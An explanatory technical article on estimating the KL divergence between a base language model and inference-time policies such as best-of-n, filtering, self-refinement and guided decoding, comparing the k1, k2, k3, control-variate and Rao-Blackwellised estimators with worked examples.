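# Estimating the sequence-level KL divergence of inference-time language model policies that have no explicit likelihood

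## What is being measured, and which policies have a computable likelihood

Operators can change how a language model responds without changing its weights. They can draw ten responses and keep the one with the highest score, discard responses that fail a safety check, have the model criticise and rewrite its own draft, or put an instruction before the user's question. Each procedure changes the probability distribution over the responses that reach the user, and researchers usually measure the distance between the original and new distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The formula uses the probability of each response under both distributions, but most of these procedures produce a response without its probability.

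*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an inference-time procedure as a mapping from one distribution over responses to another. Its examples include best-of-n sampling (drawing n responses and returning the one with the highest reward), chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before the answer) and self-consistency (answering several times and returning the most common answer). *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) uses a similar definition and extends it to Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which reach a response through a series of random proposals. From here on, x is the prompt and y is the response. The base model π0 is the unmodified model from which a procedure draws its samples, and the inference-time policy π is the resulting distribution of final responses.

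### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and for an end symbol that closes the response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, accordingly treat a language model as a distribution over all finite strings of tokens. The chain rule of probability links the steps to the string:

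π0(y|x) = π0(y₁|x) × π0(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π0(y_T|x, y₁ … y_T−1) × π0(end|x, y)

In practice one adds logarithms, because the product soon becomes too small for single-precision arithmetic. For example, the product for 300 tokens with a probability of one half each is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. With the weights, a single pass of the network over the finished text gives all the terms. Evaluating π0(y|x) for a given response therefore takes little compute, but nobody can list it for every response.

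The sequence-level KL divergence for a prompt compares the two distributions over whole responses:

KL(π||π0) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat (one bit is about 0.693 nats). The log-ratio for a single response is log π(y|x) minus log π0(y|x), and the divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from π. A log-ratio of 2 means the policy produces that response about 7.4 times as often as the base model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions assign the same probability to every response.

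The KL divergence is a sum over infinitely many strings. Amini and colleagues note that efficient exact algorithms exist for some very simple language models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but should not be expected for neural networks. Researchers therefore estimate the divergence by sampling.

The chain rule also splits the divergence by position. The sequence-level divergence is the sum, over positions, of the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, averaged over the preceding text. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), which steers a model by shifting its internal state just before the network computes token scores, uses this decomposition and notes that the preceding text must come from the steered policy, since prefixes from the base model give a different number.

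The divergence discussed so far is for one prompt, but published figures are normally averages over many. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines the averaged divergence as an expectation over a distribution of prompts. This average can hide large differences between prompts. A filter that leaves the output distribution unchanged on nine prompts in ten and has a divergence of 3 nats on the tenth averages 0.3 nats, the same as a policy with a divergence of 0.3 nats on every prompt.

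### A running example

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, which the base model gives with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A reward model, which scores responses, gives the less likely answers higher rewards. Another policy returns each answer with probability 0.25.

| Answer | π0 | π | Log-ratio | π × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.470 | −0.1175 |
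| B | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.182 | −0.0456 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.223 | 0.0558 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.916 | 0.2291 |

The last column sums to 0.122 nats. Two of the four log-ratios are negative because the policy returns A and B less often than the base model does.

KL measures how far a distribution has moved, not how much worse it has become. A policy that always returns D has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, while one that always returns A has a divergence of log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. If the rewards are right, the first policy is much better even though it moved further. Beirami and colleagues still want a small divergence because it implies that the policy largely keeps the base model's capabilities. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, describes earlier experiments in which policies optimised an imperfect proxy for human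 preference, and the true reward fell as they moved away from the base model.

### Support, and why the direction matters

Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives KL(π0||π), which for the policy in the table is 0.106 nats instead of 0.122. The gap is small here, but it becomes infinite when the two distributions differ in their support, the set of responses to which a distribution gives non-zero probability. Under the conventions for zeros in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), a response that π never produces adds nothing to KL(π||π0), while a response that π produces and π0 cannot makes it infinite.

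A policy that only selects among base-model samples never returns a response that has zero probability under the base model, so the infinite case does not arise. If the policy draws n responses and returns one of them by any rule, it can return y only if y is among the draws, which happens with probability at most n times π0(y|x). The log-ratio is therefore at most log n for every response, and so is the divergence. With ten draws, the divergence is at most 2.30 nats under any selection rule. A filter that keeps drawing until a response passes has no fixed n, but its divergence is also finite if the base model has a nonzero chance of producing a response that passes.

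In the other direction, KL(π0||π) is infinite if the policy excludes even one response that the base model can produce. Suppose a filter blocks answer A, so that the policy returns B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Then KL(π||π0) is −log 0.6, about 0.51 nats, whereas KL(π0||π) contains the term 0.4 × log(0.4/0) and is infinite. It would also be infinite if the blocked answer had a base probability of one in a billion, so KL(π0||π) cannot distinguish a light filter from a severe one. Some selection procedures exclude nothing, however. Best-of-n returns even A when all n draws are A, and Mroueh gives a finite bound for it in this direction, n − 1 − log n.

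Decoding settings can also make the divergence infinite in the usual direction, KL(π||π0). A network that spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary gives every finite string a nonzero probability, but many deployments sample only from the most likely tokens at each step and set the probability of the rest to zero. If π0 includes that truncation, a policy with a different prompt or a rewriting step may produce a response that π0 cannot, which makes KL(π||π0) infinite. The decoding settings are therefore part of the definition of π0. Amini and colleagues assume a finite divergence, which is reasonable for two untruncated models but needs checking in other cases.

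### Discarding information cannot raise the divergence

Passing two distributions through the same processing step, whether deterministic or random, never increases the KL divergence between them. This is the data-processing inequality, and it is very useful when likelihoods are missing. Van Erven and Harremoës prove it for a whole family of divergences and give the intuition that grouping observations together should not make two distributions easier to tell apart. A one-to-one relabelling leaves the divergence unchanged, a fact Mroueh relies on for best-of-n.

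In the running example, suppose we record only whether the answer was in {A, B} or {C, D}. The base model has probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 for these groups, the uniform policy has 0.5 and 0.5, and the divergence falls from 0.122 to 0.087 nats. If we instead group A with D and B with C, both have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, so the divergence is zero even though the uniform policy differs from the base model. A coarse description of responses therefore gives a valid lower bound on the full divergence, but the bound may be uninformative.

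The inequality also gives an upper bound. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list the special case for pairs, in which the divergence between two distributions over pairs is at least the divergence between their distributions over one member of the pair. If each pair is a visible answer and the hidden draft behind it, the divergence over pairs is an upper bound on the divergence over answers alone.

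### Four levels of access to the policy

One term of the log-ratio, log π0(y|x), is usually available, since anyone with the model's weights can compute it for a given response in a single forward pass. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) states that in practice there is no access to a closed form of the reference policy, which is fair for the distribution as a whole but does not prevent evaluating it at one response. The other term, log π(y|x), is harder to obtain, and what an observer can learn about it depends on the inference-time procedure.

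The likelihood can be computed exactly for a policy that puts the same instruction in front of every question. π(y|x) is then the probability that the base network gives to y after the longer input, and computing it takes one more pass. Token-level guidance also has a computable likelihood. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), the guided policy multiplies the base probability of each candidate token by exp(value/β), where the value estimates the reward that the token leads to and β controls how strongly the value counts. It then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. That constant is a sum over the vocabulary, perhaps a hundred thousand terms, rather than over all possible responses. π(y|x) is the product of the guided token probabilities.

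Selection procedures have a known formula for the likelihood of a response, but it contains unknown quantities. In rejection sampling, where the operator draws until a response passes a filter, the unknown is the acceptance rate w, the probability that one base-model sample passes. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues express the likelihood of a response y using the probability that a new base-model sample scores no higher than y and the probability that it scores strictly lower. Both are unknown but can be estimated by drawing more samples from the base model. Soft best-of-n, which draws N responses and returns one at random with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward, raises a similar problem. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes it as a way to approximate a reward-weighted version of the base model using only base-model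 samples and reward evaluations.

In self-refinement the model writes a draft, criticises it and writes a final response. The draft and the critique are the trace, which the user does not see. Given one particular trace z, the probability of the final response is easy to compute. The likelihood that the KL formula needs is the total over all traces,

π(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) π(y|x, z)

and that sum is out of reach. The one trace that did occur can be a poor guide to it. Imagine two equally likely drafts, one of which leads to answer A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The policy returns A half the time, but whoever looks at a single trace computes 0.9 or 0.1 and never 0.5. Self-consistency with chains of reasoning combines this difficulty with the one for selection: the formula for the vote needs the probability of each answer, which is itself a sum over chains. And if the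 base model reasons before it answers, π0(y|x) is a sum over traces as well, so the half of the log-ratio that looked easy no longer is.

The last case is a closed service that returns only text. The service may use a hidden instruction, a filter, a reranker or several of these, and a customer has no formula for the likelihood and no trace to condition on. The level of access therefore depends on who is measuring as well as on the procedure. For example, the engineer who runs a best-of-n system can see every draw and its score, while a customer of the same system sees only the one response it returns.

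## The naive estimator, control variates and k3

If an engineer can compute the likelihood of any response under both the policy and the base model, as with a fixed instruction in front of every question, the only remaining choice is how to average the results. Of the three formulas in common use, k3 is popular because its estimates vary much less than a plain average when the policy has barely moved from the base model. It can be far noisier than the plain average when the policy has moved further, and its mean is wrong if the policy excludes some responses.

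### The average log-ratio

Since the divergence is an average log-ratio, the naive estimator draws M responses y₁ … y_M from the policy and takes the sample average:

k1 = (1/M) Σ_m [log π(y_m|x) − log π0(y_m|x)]

The label comes from *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post that compares k1 with two alternatives, k2 and k3. Every term in the sum has the divergence as its mean, so k1 is unbiased for any M. If the draws are independent, the variance of the estimate is Var[log-ratio]/M, and its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√M. The engineer can estimate Var[log-ratio] from the same M log-ratios.

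In the running example, where the policy returns the four answers equally often, the divergence is 0.122 nats, but the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.521, more than four times as large. With 100 draws, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.052, and reducing that to a tenth of the divergence takes about 1,800. With few draws, the estimate can be negative.

The draws have to come from π. Averaging the same log-ratio over responses from the base model gives −KL(π0||π), which is −0.106 here. If the draws come from a third distribution, the engineer must multiply each term by π(y|x) divided by the probability of y under that distribution. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, draws responses from an older copy of the policy and mistakenly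 leaves this weight out of its KL term.

### k2 and k3

Schulman's two alternatives are never negative. Write r for π0(y|x)/π(y|x), so that the log-ratio is −log r. Then, for a single response,

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

With M responses, one averages these values just as for k1. In the running example the mean of each estimator is the plain average of its column:

| Answer | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
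|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | −0.470 | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| B | 1.2 | −0.182 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.420 | 0.316 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.122 | 0.143 | 0.122 |
| Standard deviation | 0.447 | 0.521 | 0.164 | 0.121 |

k3 = r − 1 − log r is never negative because log r is concave. Its curve lies on or below its tangent at r = 1, which is the line r − 1, so log r ≤ r − 1 for every positive r. k3 equals zero only when r = 1, where the policy and the base model give the response the same probability.

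k3 has the right mean in this example because r has a mean of 1 under the policy:

Σ_y π(y|x) × π0(y|x)/π(y|x) = Σ_y π0(y|x) = 1

The extra term r − 1 therefore averages to zero, and what remains is the log-ratio.

When the two distributions are close, k2 and k3 vary much less than k1. If r = 1 + δ with δ small, log r is approximately δ − δ²/2, so k1 is about −δ + δ²/2, while k2 and k3 are both about δ²/2. The average of δ is zero, so the −δ term in k1 adds only noise, and for δ = 0.01 it is 200 times as large as the δ²/2 term that estimates the divergence.

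k2 achieves this at the price of a bias. Its mean is half the sum of Var[log-ratio] and the squared divergence, which is close to the divergence for small changes but not in general. In the running example it is 17% too high. For a policy that always returns D, k2 gives 2.65 nats when the divergence is 2.30, and for one that always returns A it gives 0.42 when the divergence is 0.92, so the error can go in either direction. Schulman explains the low bias near agreement by noting that the mean of k2 belongs to the f-divergences, a family of distances between distributions that includes KL. After rescaling, the smooth members of the family all reduce to the same quadratic function when the distributions are close.

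Schulman tested the estimators numerically with ten million draws from one normal distribution, which he compared with another of the same width. With the means 0.1 apart, the true divergence is 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of a single k1 value was 20 times the divergence, against 1.42 times for both k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. With the means 1 apart, the true divergence is 0.5 nats. The standard deviation was then 2 times the divergence for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and the bias of k2 was 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appears strictly better than k2. Its advantage over k1 was much smaller in the second test. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the divergence takes 40,000 draws with k1 and about 200 with k3 in the first test, a factor of 200, but 400 and about 290 in the second, a factor of 1.4.

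*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports a similar comparison on small discrete distributions, with the squared error averaged over 100 simulations. With few draws, k2 had a smaller error than k1. As the number of draws grew, k1's error kept falling, while k2's levelled off because of its bias. k3 did better than k1 overall.

An estimator that measures the divergence well does not necessarily give a good training signal. Tang and Munos show that differentiating k1 as a loss gives a gradient of zero on average, and that differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(π0||π). Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimator of the divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) found that some such mismatches between estimator and gradient made training unstable.

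### k3 as a control variate

A control variate is a term of known mean that one adds to an estimator to reduce its variance. If the term tends to be low when the estimator is too high, part of the noise cancels. Here the term is g = r − 1, with mean zero, and the general estimator for one response is

log-ratio + α (r − 1)

for some fixed coefficient α. Setting α to 0 gives k1 and setting it to 1 gives k3. As long as g has mean zero, the estimator is unbiased for every α, and only the variance depends on the choice. For M independent responses the variance is

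(Var[log-ratio] + α² Var[g] + 2α Cov[log-ratio, g]) / M

This is a parabola in α. Its minimum lies where the derivative, 2α Var[g] + 2 Cov[log-ratio, g], is zero, so the optimal coefficient is

α* = −Cov[log-ratio, g] / Var[g]

The covariance has a simple form. Because g has mean zero, the covariance is just the average product of g and the log-ratio:

Cov = Σ_y π(y|x) [π0(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1] log [π(y|x)/π0(y|x)]

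Multiplying out the bracket gives Σ π0 log(π/π0) minus Σ π log(π/π0), and therefore

Cov = −KL(π0||π) − KL(π||π0)

Amini and colleagues prove this identity in their paper on KL estimation. The covariance is negative whenever the two distributions differ, so a small enough positive coefficient always reduces the variance, and how small depends on Var[g]. Substituting α = 1 into the variance formula shows that k3 has lower variance than k1 exactly when Var[g] is less than twice the sum of the two divergences, or equivalently when α* exceeds one half.

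In the running example, the covariance is −0.228 and Var[g] is 0.2, so the optimal coefficient is 1.14. It would give a standard deviation of 0.103, compared with 0.121 for k3 and 0.521 for k1. The coefficient of 1 used in k3 is therefore nearly optimal here, but it is not guaranteed to be for other distributions. Schulman notes that the optimal coefficient depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, and he picks 1 because it makes every value non-negative.

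### Why coefficient 1 can raise the variance

The variance of g is

Var[g] = Σ_y π0(y|x)² / π(y|x) − 1

The policy's probability is in the denominator, so a response that is likely under the base model but very unlikely under the policy makes a huge contribution when it is sampled. Such responses are rarely sampled.

Suppose the policy in the running example returns A with probability 0.001 and B, C and D with probability 0.333 each. The divergence is 0.60 nats. In the sum, the term for A is 0.4²/0.001 = 160, and the other terms are small by comparison. For a single draw, the standard deviation is 0.50 for k1 and 12.4 for k3. The optimal coefficient, 0.017, reduces the standard deviation only from k1's 0.50 to 0.45.

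The standard deviation does not fully describe how such an estimator behaves. In 100 draws from this policy, A has a 90% chance of not appearing. The k3 average is then typically around 0.21 nats, about a third of the true value, and the draws look consistent. If A appears once, its k3 value of 393 raises the average to about 4.1. The mean over many repetitions is correct, but nearly every individual estimate is well below the true value or far above it. k1 does not have this problem, because the log-ratio of A is only −6 and a single appearance changes the average by about 0.07.

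The normal distributions in Schulman's test make it possible to follow this as the policy moves away. If the means are μ apart, the divergence is μ²/2, Var[log-ratio] is μ² and Var[g] is exp(μ²) − 1. The variance of k1 grows in proportion to the divergence while that of g grows exponentially. Putting these into the formulas above gives, for a single draw:

| Divergence (nats) | SD of k1 | SD of k3 | Optimal coefficient | SD with optimal coefficient |
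|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.995 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 7.0 | 0.075 | 1.92 |
| 6.7 | 3.66 | 812 | 0.00002 | 3.66 |

The first two rows are Schulman's cases, and the standard deviations agree with those he measured. k3 loses its advantage over k1 at a divergence of about 0.63 nats, slightly above his second case. At 6.7 nats, even the best coefficient gives practically no improvement, because it is so close to zero that the estimator is almost identical to k1. The crossover point differs for other pairs of distributions, and for best-of-n with continuous rewards the variance of k3 is infinite.

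Length makes the problem worse, since the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If A to D in the original running example are tokens, and a response consists of 100 independent draws, the divergence is 12.2 nats and the log-ratio, a sum of 100 independent terms, has a standard deviation of 5.2. The mean of r² is 1.2 for one token and 1.2 to the power of 100 for the whole response, so r has a standard deviation of about 9,100. k3 is already worse than k1 at nine tokens.

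Training programs usually avoid the product by computing k3 for each token and summing the results, as Shah and colleagues do in their definition of the estimator. Given the text so far, the ratio for the next token also has mean 1, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level divergence. It is also never negative. In the 100-token example its standard deviation is 1.2, which is less than a quarter of k1's and several thousand times smaller than that of k3 computed on whole responses. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported k3 was computed per token or on whole responses. The per-token version also needs the policy's next-token probabilities, which are available for a fixed prompt but not for a procedure that selects among finished responses.

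### Policies that exclude responses

The argument that r has mean 1 contains a hidden condition. The average runs over responses that π can produce, and only if these include everything the base model can produce do their base-model probabilities add up to 1. In general, let S be the support of π, and let π0(S) be the probability that a base-model response falls in S. Then

mean of r = Σ_{y in S} π(y|x) × π0(y|x)/π(y|x) = π0(S)

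and so

mean of k3 = KL(π||π0) + π0(S) − 1

k1 needs no such condition. Its mean is the divergence whenever the divergence is finite.

Suppose the policy returns only C or D, in the same proportions as the base model, so C has probability 2/3 and D has 1/3. Both answers have the same log-ratio, log(1/0.3), so the divergence is 1.204 nats and k1 equals 1.204 on every draw. Since r is 0.3 on every draw, k3 is always 0.3 − 1 + 1.204, or 0.504. More draws do not correct this error, and an engineer could not detect it by comparing the estimators' variances, because both are zero.

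The shortfall is 1 − π0(S), which is never more than 1 nat, but the relative error is largest for the mildest filters. If a filter removes responses that make up 1% of the base model's output and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, the divergence is 0.01005 nats and k3 gives 0.00005, about 0.5% of the true value. If only one response in a million passes the filter, the divergence is 13.8 nats and k3 gives 12.8, which is only about 7% too low. k3 is positive in both cases, so the error cannot be detected from its sign either.

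The per-token version copes best with long responses, but truncated sampling damages it most because the shortfalls add up across tokens. Suppose the base model samples from its full vocabulary, and the policy is the same model with a decoder that discards the least likely tokens at each step. For simplicity, suppose the discarded tokens always hold exactly 5% of the probability. Over 300 tokens, the log-ratio is 300 × log(1/0.95), or 15.4 nats, for every response. k3 on whole responses gives 14.4, while the per-token version falls short by 0.05 at every step and gives a total of 0.39.

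Zhang and colleagues show that k3 estimates the unnormalised KL divergence, which helps explain the error. This divergence allows distributions whose total mass is not 1, and adds the mass of the second distribution minus the mass of the first to the ordinary formula. The correction is zero for two full probability distributions. However, draws from π fall only inside S, where π0 has mass π0(S).

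By the same formula, r − π0(S) has mean zero, so adding it in place of r − 1 corrects the mean, and in the worked case it gives 1.204 again. This requires knowing π0(S), which the two likelihoods of the sampled responses do not give on their own. If r − 1 is used instead, every nonzero coefficient α leaves a bias of α(π0(S) − 1), which tuning α for low variance cannot remove. The identity for the covariance also fails, because KL(π0||π) is infinite.

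### An experiment with film reviews

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a real language model. Their base model was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after fine-tuning on film reviews from the website IMDb. They trained it further to write positive reviews using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. For each training prompt they sampled four responses, formed all six pairs and let a sentiment classifier choose the more positive response in each. The resulting model plays the part of π. For the test they took the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts and drew 4,000 responses to each. They then computed each estimator with M responses at a time and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, in nats:

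| Estimator | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, optimal coefficient | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

The standard deviation of k3 was about 16 times that of k1. The optimal coefficient, estimated from 1,000 samples, made no visible difference to k1, which is roughly what we would expect from the normal distributions at this divergence.

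The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from survey statistics, counts each distinct response once and weights its log-ratio by π(y|x) / (1 − (1 − π(y|x))^M), where the denominator is the probability that the response appears at least once in M draws. For M = 1 this is identical to k1. For larger M it would differ if responses often repeated, as they would with only four possible answers. A film review is so unlikely to be drawn twice that the denominator is practically M × π(y|x) and the weight is practically 1/M, as in the average of k1 over the draws.

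Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean of k3 to numerical instability in computing the likelihood ratio r, and its spread to the large variance of r, which they say can be unbounded for some prompts. The problem was worst for neutral and negative prompts. For these, the original model often writes a negative review but the tuned model almost never does, so the occasional negative review among the samples has a very large r.

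The heavy tail may also explain the low mean. On the same draws, the k3 average minus the k1 average equals the average of r minus 1, so a gap of −0.48 means that r averaged 0.52 over the experiment when it should have averaged 1. Rounding errors could cause this. The two million draws could also have missed responses that hold about half of the base model's probability, just as 100 draws from the small example usually miss A. The published averages are consistent with both explanations.

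Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, repeated the experiment with a model they tuned themselves using the same recipe. For M = 1, they report a mean of 6.69 and a standard deviation of 3.32 for k1, compared with 6.47 and 35.67 for k3. These standard deviations are much larger than the earlier ones, probably because they describe a single prompt, while Amini and colleagues report the spread of an average over all 512. Dividing 3.32 by the square root of 512 gives 0.15, close to their 0.16. With one response to one prompt, the standard deviation of k3 was therefore more than five times the divergence being estimated. Even 35.67 may be too low. If log-ratios followed the normal model above, k3 would have a standard deviation of around 800 at this divergence, mostly because of responses too rare to appear in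 4,000 draws.

The two experiments disagree about how well a fitted coefficient works. Re and colleagues found that fitting the coefficient reduced the spread of k3 only to 11.44, still more than three times that of k1, with a mean of 6.36. In theory the optimal coefficient can never do worse than k1, since a coefficient of zero gives k1 itself. But Var[g] has to be estimated from a sample, and a sample that misses the rare responses gives too small a variance and hence too large a coefficient. That would explain the result, though the paper does not discuss it. Cross-fitting, which means fitting the coefficient on one part of the draws and applying it to the rest, keeps the estimate unbiased but does not help if both parts miss the tail.

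Both experiments used a fine-tuned model, which has its own weights and gives an exact likelihood for every response, so neither tested an inference-time policy that selects or filters responses. Re and colleagues also sampled at temperature 1 and discarded no tokens, so their policy could still produce anything the base model could. Even with no responses excluded, their k3 average fell 0.22 nats short, and a filter would lower it further.

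## When fixed prompts and token-level guided decoding give an exact likelihood

The fine-tuned model in the film-review experiments has an exact likelihood because it computes a complete next-token distribution at every step. Some inference-time policies do the same without changing the model's weights. A policy has an exact likelihood if it draws each token, including the end symbol, from a normalised distribution that can be computed from the prompt and the tokens so far (the prefix). The likelihood of a response is then the product of its token probabilities, as it is for the base model.

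A repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, meets the condition because the earlier tokens are part of the prefix. So does a decoder that blocks any token that would break a required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Drawing ten finished responses and returning one does not meet it, because the procedure never computes a next-token distribution for the response it returns.

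### Fixed prompts

For a policy that puts a fixed instruction s in front of every question, the log-ratio of a response is

log π0(y|s, x) − log π0(y|x)

The network computes the response's log-probability given the instruction while generating the response. Computing the log-probability without the instruction takes one more pass over the same response tokens. If the response has a log-probability of −212 with the instruction and −219 without it, the log-ratio is 7 nats. The log-ratio does not include the probability of the instruction itself.

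*PREADD* (2023) describes a prompt's effect as the difference between each token's log-probability with and without the prompt. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of these differences over its tokens. The method multiplies the difference by a coefficient to strengthen or weaken the prompt's influence. With a coefficient other than 1, the token probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the decoder has to renormalise them at every step, and the log-ratio must include the normalising constants. The likelihood is still exact and takes only two passes to compute.

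### Guided decoding

A guided decoder has the same structure, with a value in place of the effect of a prompt:

π(token|prefix) = π0(token|prefix) × exp(value/β) / C(prefix)

C(prefix) is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary. The log-ratio of a response is therefore the sum, over its tokens, of value/β − log C(prefix).

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict the average reward the base model would earn by continuing from a given prefix. This prediction is the value in the formula, and they write λ for 1/β. If the predictions are correct, the guided distribution at each prefix maximises expected value minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model's next-token distribution.

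The likelihood is exact even if the predictions are poor, because it is computed for the decoder actually used, not an ideal one. In the experiments in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, controlled decoding failed to improve on the base model Llama 3 8B Instruct, but its likelihood was no harder to compute than in the settings where it worked.

Mudgal and colleagues report divergence as the log-ratio averaged over prompts and responses, which is what k1 estimates, and they vary λ to plot reward against divergence. For best-of-n and a variant that selects among blocks of tokens, they use upper bounds instead. Their charts therefore show measured divergences and upper bounds on the same axis, which may make the selection methods look further from the base model than they are. They focus on divergences below 10 nats because policies above that show clear signs of overfitting to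 the reward.

### A bound from the size of the values

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* gives an upper bound on the divergence of a guided decoder. If responses have at most T tokens and all values lie between 0 and B, then

KL(π||π0) ≤ TB/β

Since no value is negative, exp(value/β) is at least 1, so C is at least 1 and log C is at least 0. The log-ratio of each token is therefore at most B/β, and the log-ratio of a response with T tokens is at most TB/β. This bound holds for every response, so it also holds for the average.

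The bound is often too loose to be useful. In one of the paper's settings, the best B was 10. With β = 1 and 128 tokens, that gives a bound of 1,280 nats, while Mudgal and colleagues stop at 10 nats.

A much tighter bound holds for weak guidance. If all the values are multiplied by a factor s that rises from 0 to 1, the KL divergence between the next-token distributions grows at a rate of s times the variance of value/β under the guided distribution. Because value/β lies in an interval of width B/β, its variance is at most (B/β)²/4. Integrating over s gives a KL divergence of at most (B/β)²/8 per prefix, and so at most T(B/β)²/8 for the response. With B/β = 0.1 and 300 tokens, this bound is 0.375 nats, while TB/β is 30. The new bound is smaller whenever B/β is below 8.

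Both bounds assume that the decoder samples from the full guided distribution, but the paper's experiments decode greedily, always taking the token with the highest score. A greedy decoder returns one response per prompt with probability 1, so its divergence from the sampled base model is exactly −log π0(y|x), which a single forward pass of the base model computes. This divergence can exceed TB/β. Without guidance, B and the bound are both 0, but if the base model gives each of the 128 chosen tokens a probability of 0.6, the divergence is 65 nats.

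One of the decoders in the paper, ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search), also considers only the base model's 10 most likely tokens at each step. When ARGS samples among these tokens, the normalising constant is a sum over the ten and can be less than 1. If the ten tokens have total base probability m, the constant is at least m, and the log-ratio of a token is at most B/β − log m. With m = 0.95 at every step, the −log m term adds at most 6.6 nats over 128 tokens.

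### What "exact" refers to

When a policy has an exact likelihood, we can compute the exact log-ratio of any given response. We can also compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at any given prefix by summing over the vocabulary. But we can compute the exact KL divergence over all responses only if we can enumerate them, for example when the policy must answer with one of four letters. Otherwise, we still have to estimate it by sampling.

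The chain rule connects the three quantities. Write D(prefix) for the KL divergence between the next-token distributions at a prefix:

D(prefix) = Σ_v π(v|prefix) log [π(v|prefix) / π0(v|prefix)]

where v runs over the vocabulary and the end symbol. The log-ratio of a response is a sum of token log-ratios, and if the prefix is held fixed, the average log-ratio of the next token is D(prefix). Averaging over responses drawn from π therefore gives

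KL(π||π0) = average over y from π of Σ_t D(x, y₁ … y_t−1)

In a simple example, each response has two tokens, Yes or No followed by a full stop or an exclamation mark. The base model gives each option a probability of 0.5. The policy generates Yes with probability 0.8 and No with probability 0.2. It keeps the base model's punctuation probabilities after Yes, but generates a full stop with probability 0.9 after No.

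At the first token, D is 0.193 nats. At the second, it is 0 after Yes and 0.368 after No. The policy generates No with probability 0.2, so the sequence-level divergence is 0.193 + 0.2 × 0.368, or 0.266 nats. If we sampled the prefixes from the base model, which generates No with probability 0.5, we would get 0.193 + 0.5 × 0.368, or 0.377 nats. This is 41% too high.

### The Rao-Blackwellised estimator

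The decomposition suggests an estimator. Draw M responses from the policy, compute D at every prefix along each response, add up the values for each response and average the sums. Every token's log-ratio has then been replaced by its average given the prefix. Amini and colleagues introduced this for language models, and the name comes from the Rao-Blackwell theorem in statistics. In the example, a single response gives the following values:

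| Response | π0 | π | k1 | Rao-Blackwellised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes. | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.470 | 0.193 |
| Yes! | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.470 | 0.193 |
| No. | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.329 | 0.561 |
| No! | 0.25 | 0.02 | −2.526 | 0.561 |
| Mean under π | | | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.503 | 0.147 |

The Rao-Blackwellised estimator is unbiased by the chain rule, and it is never negative because every D is a KL divergence. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimate to a tenth of the divergence takes about 360 draws with k1 and 31 with this estimator. Unlike k3, it also works for policies that exclude tokens. For the decoder in the previous section that discarded exactly 5% of the probability at each of 300 steps, D is −log 0.95 at every prefix, so every response gives the correct 15.4 nats.

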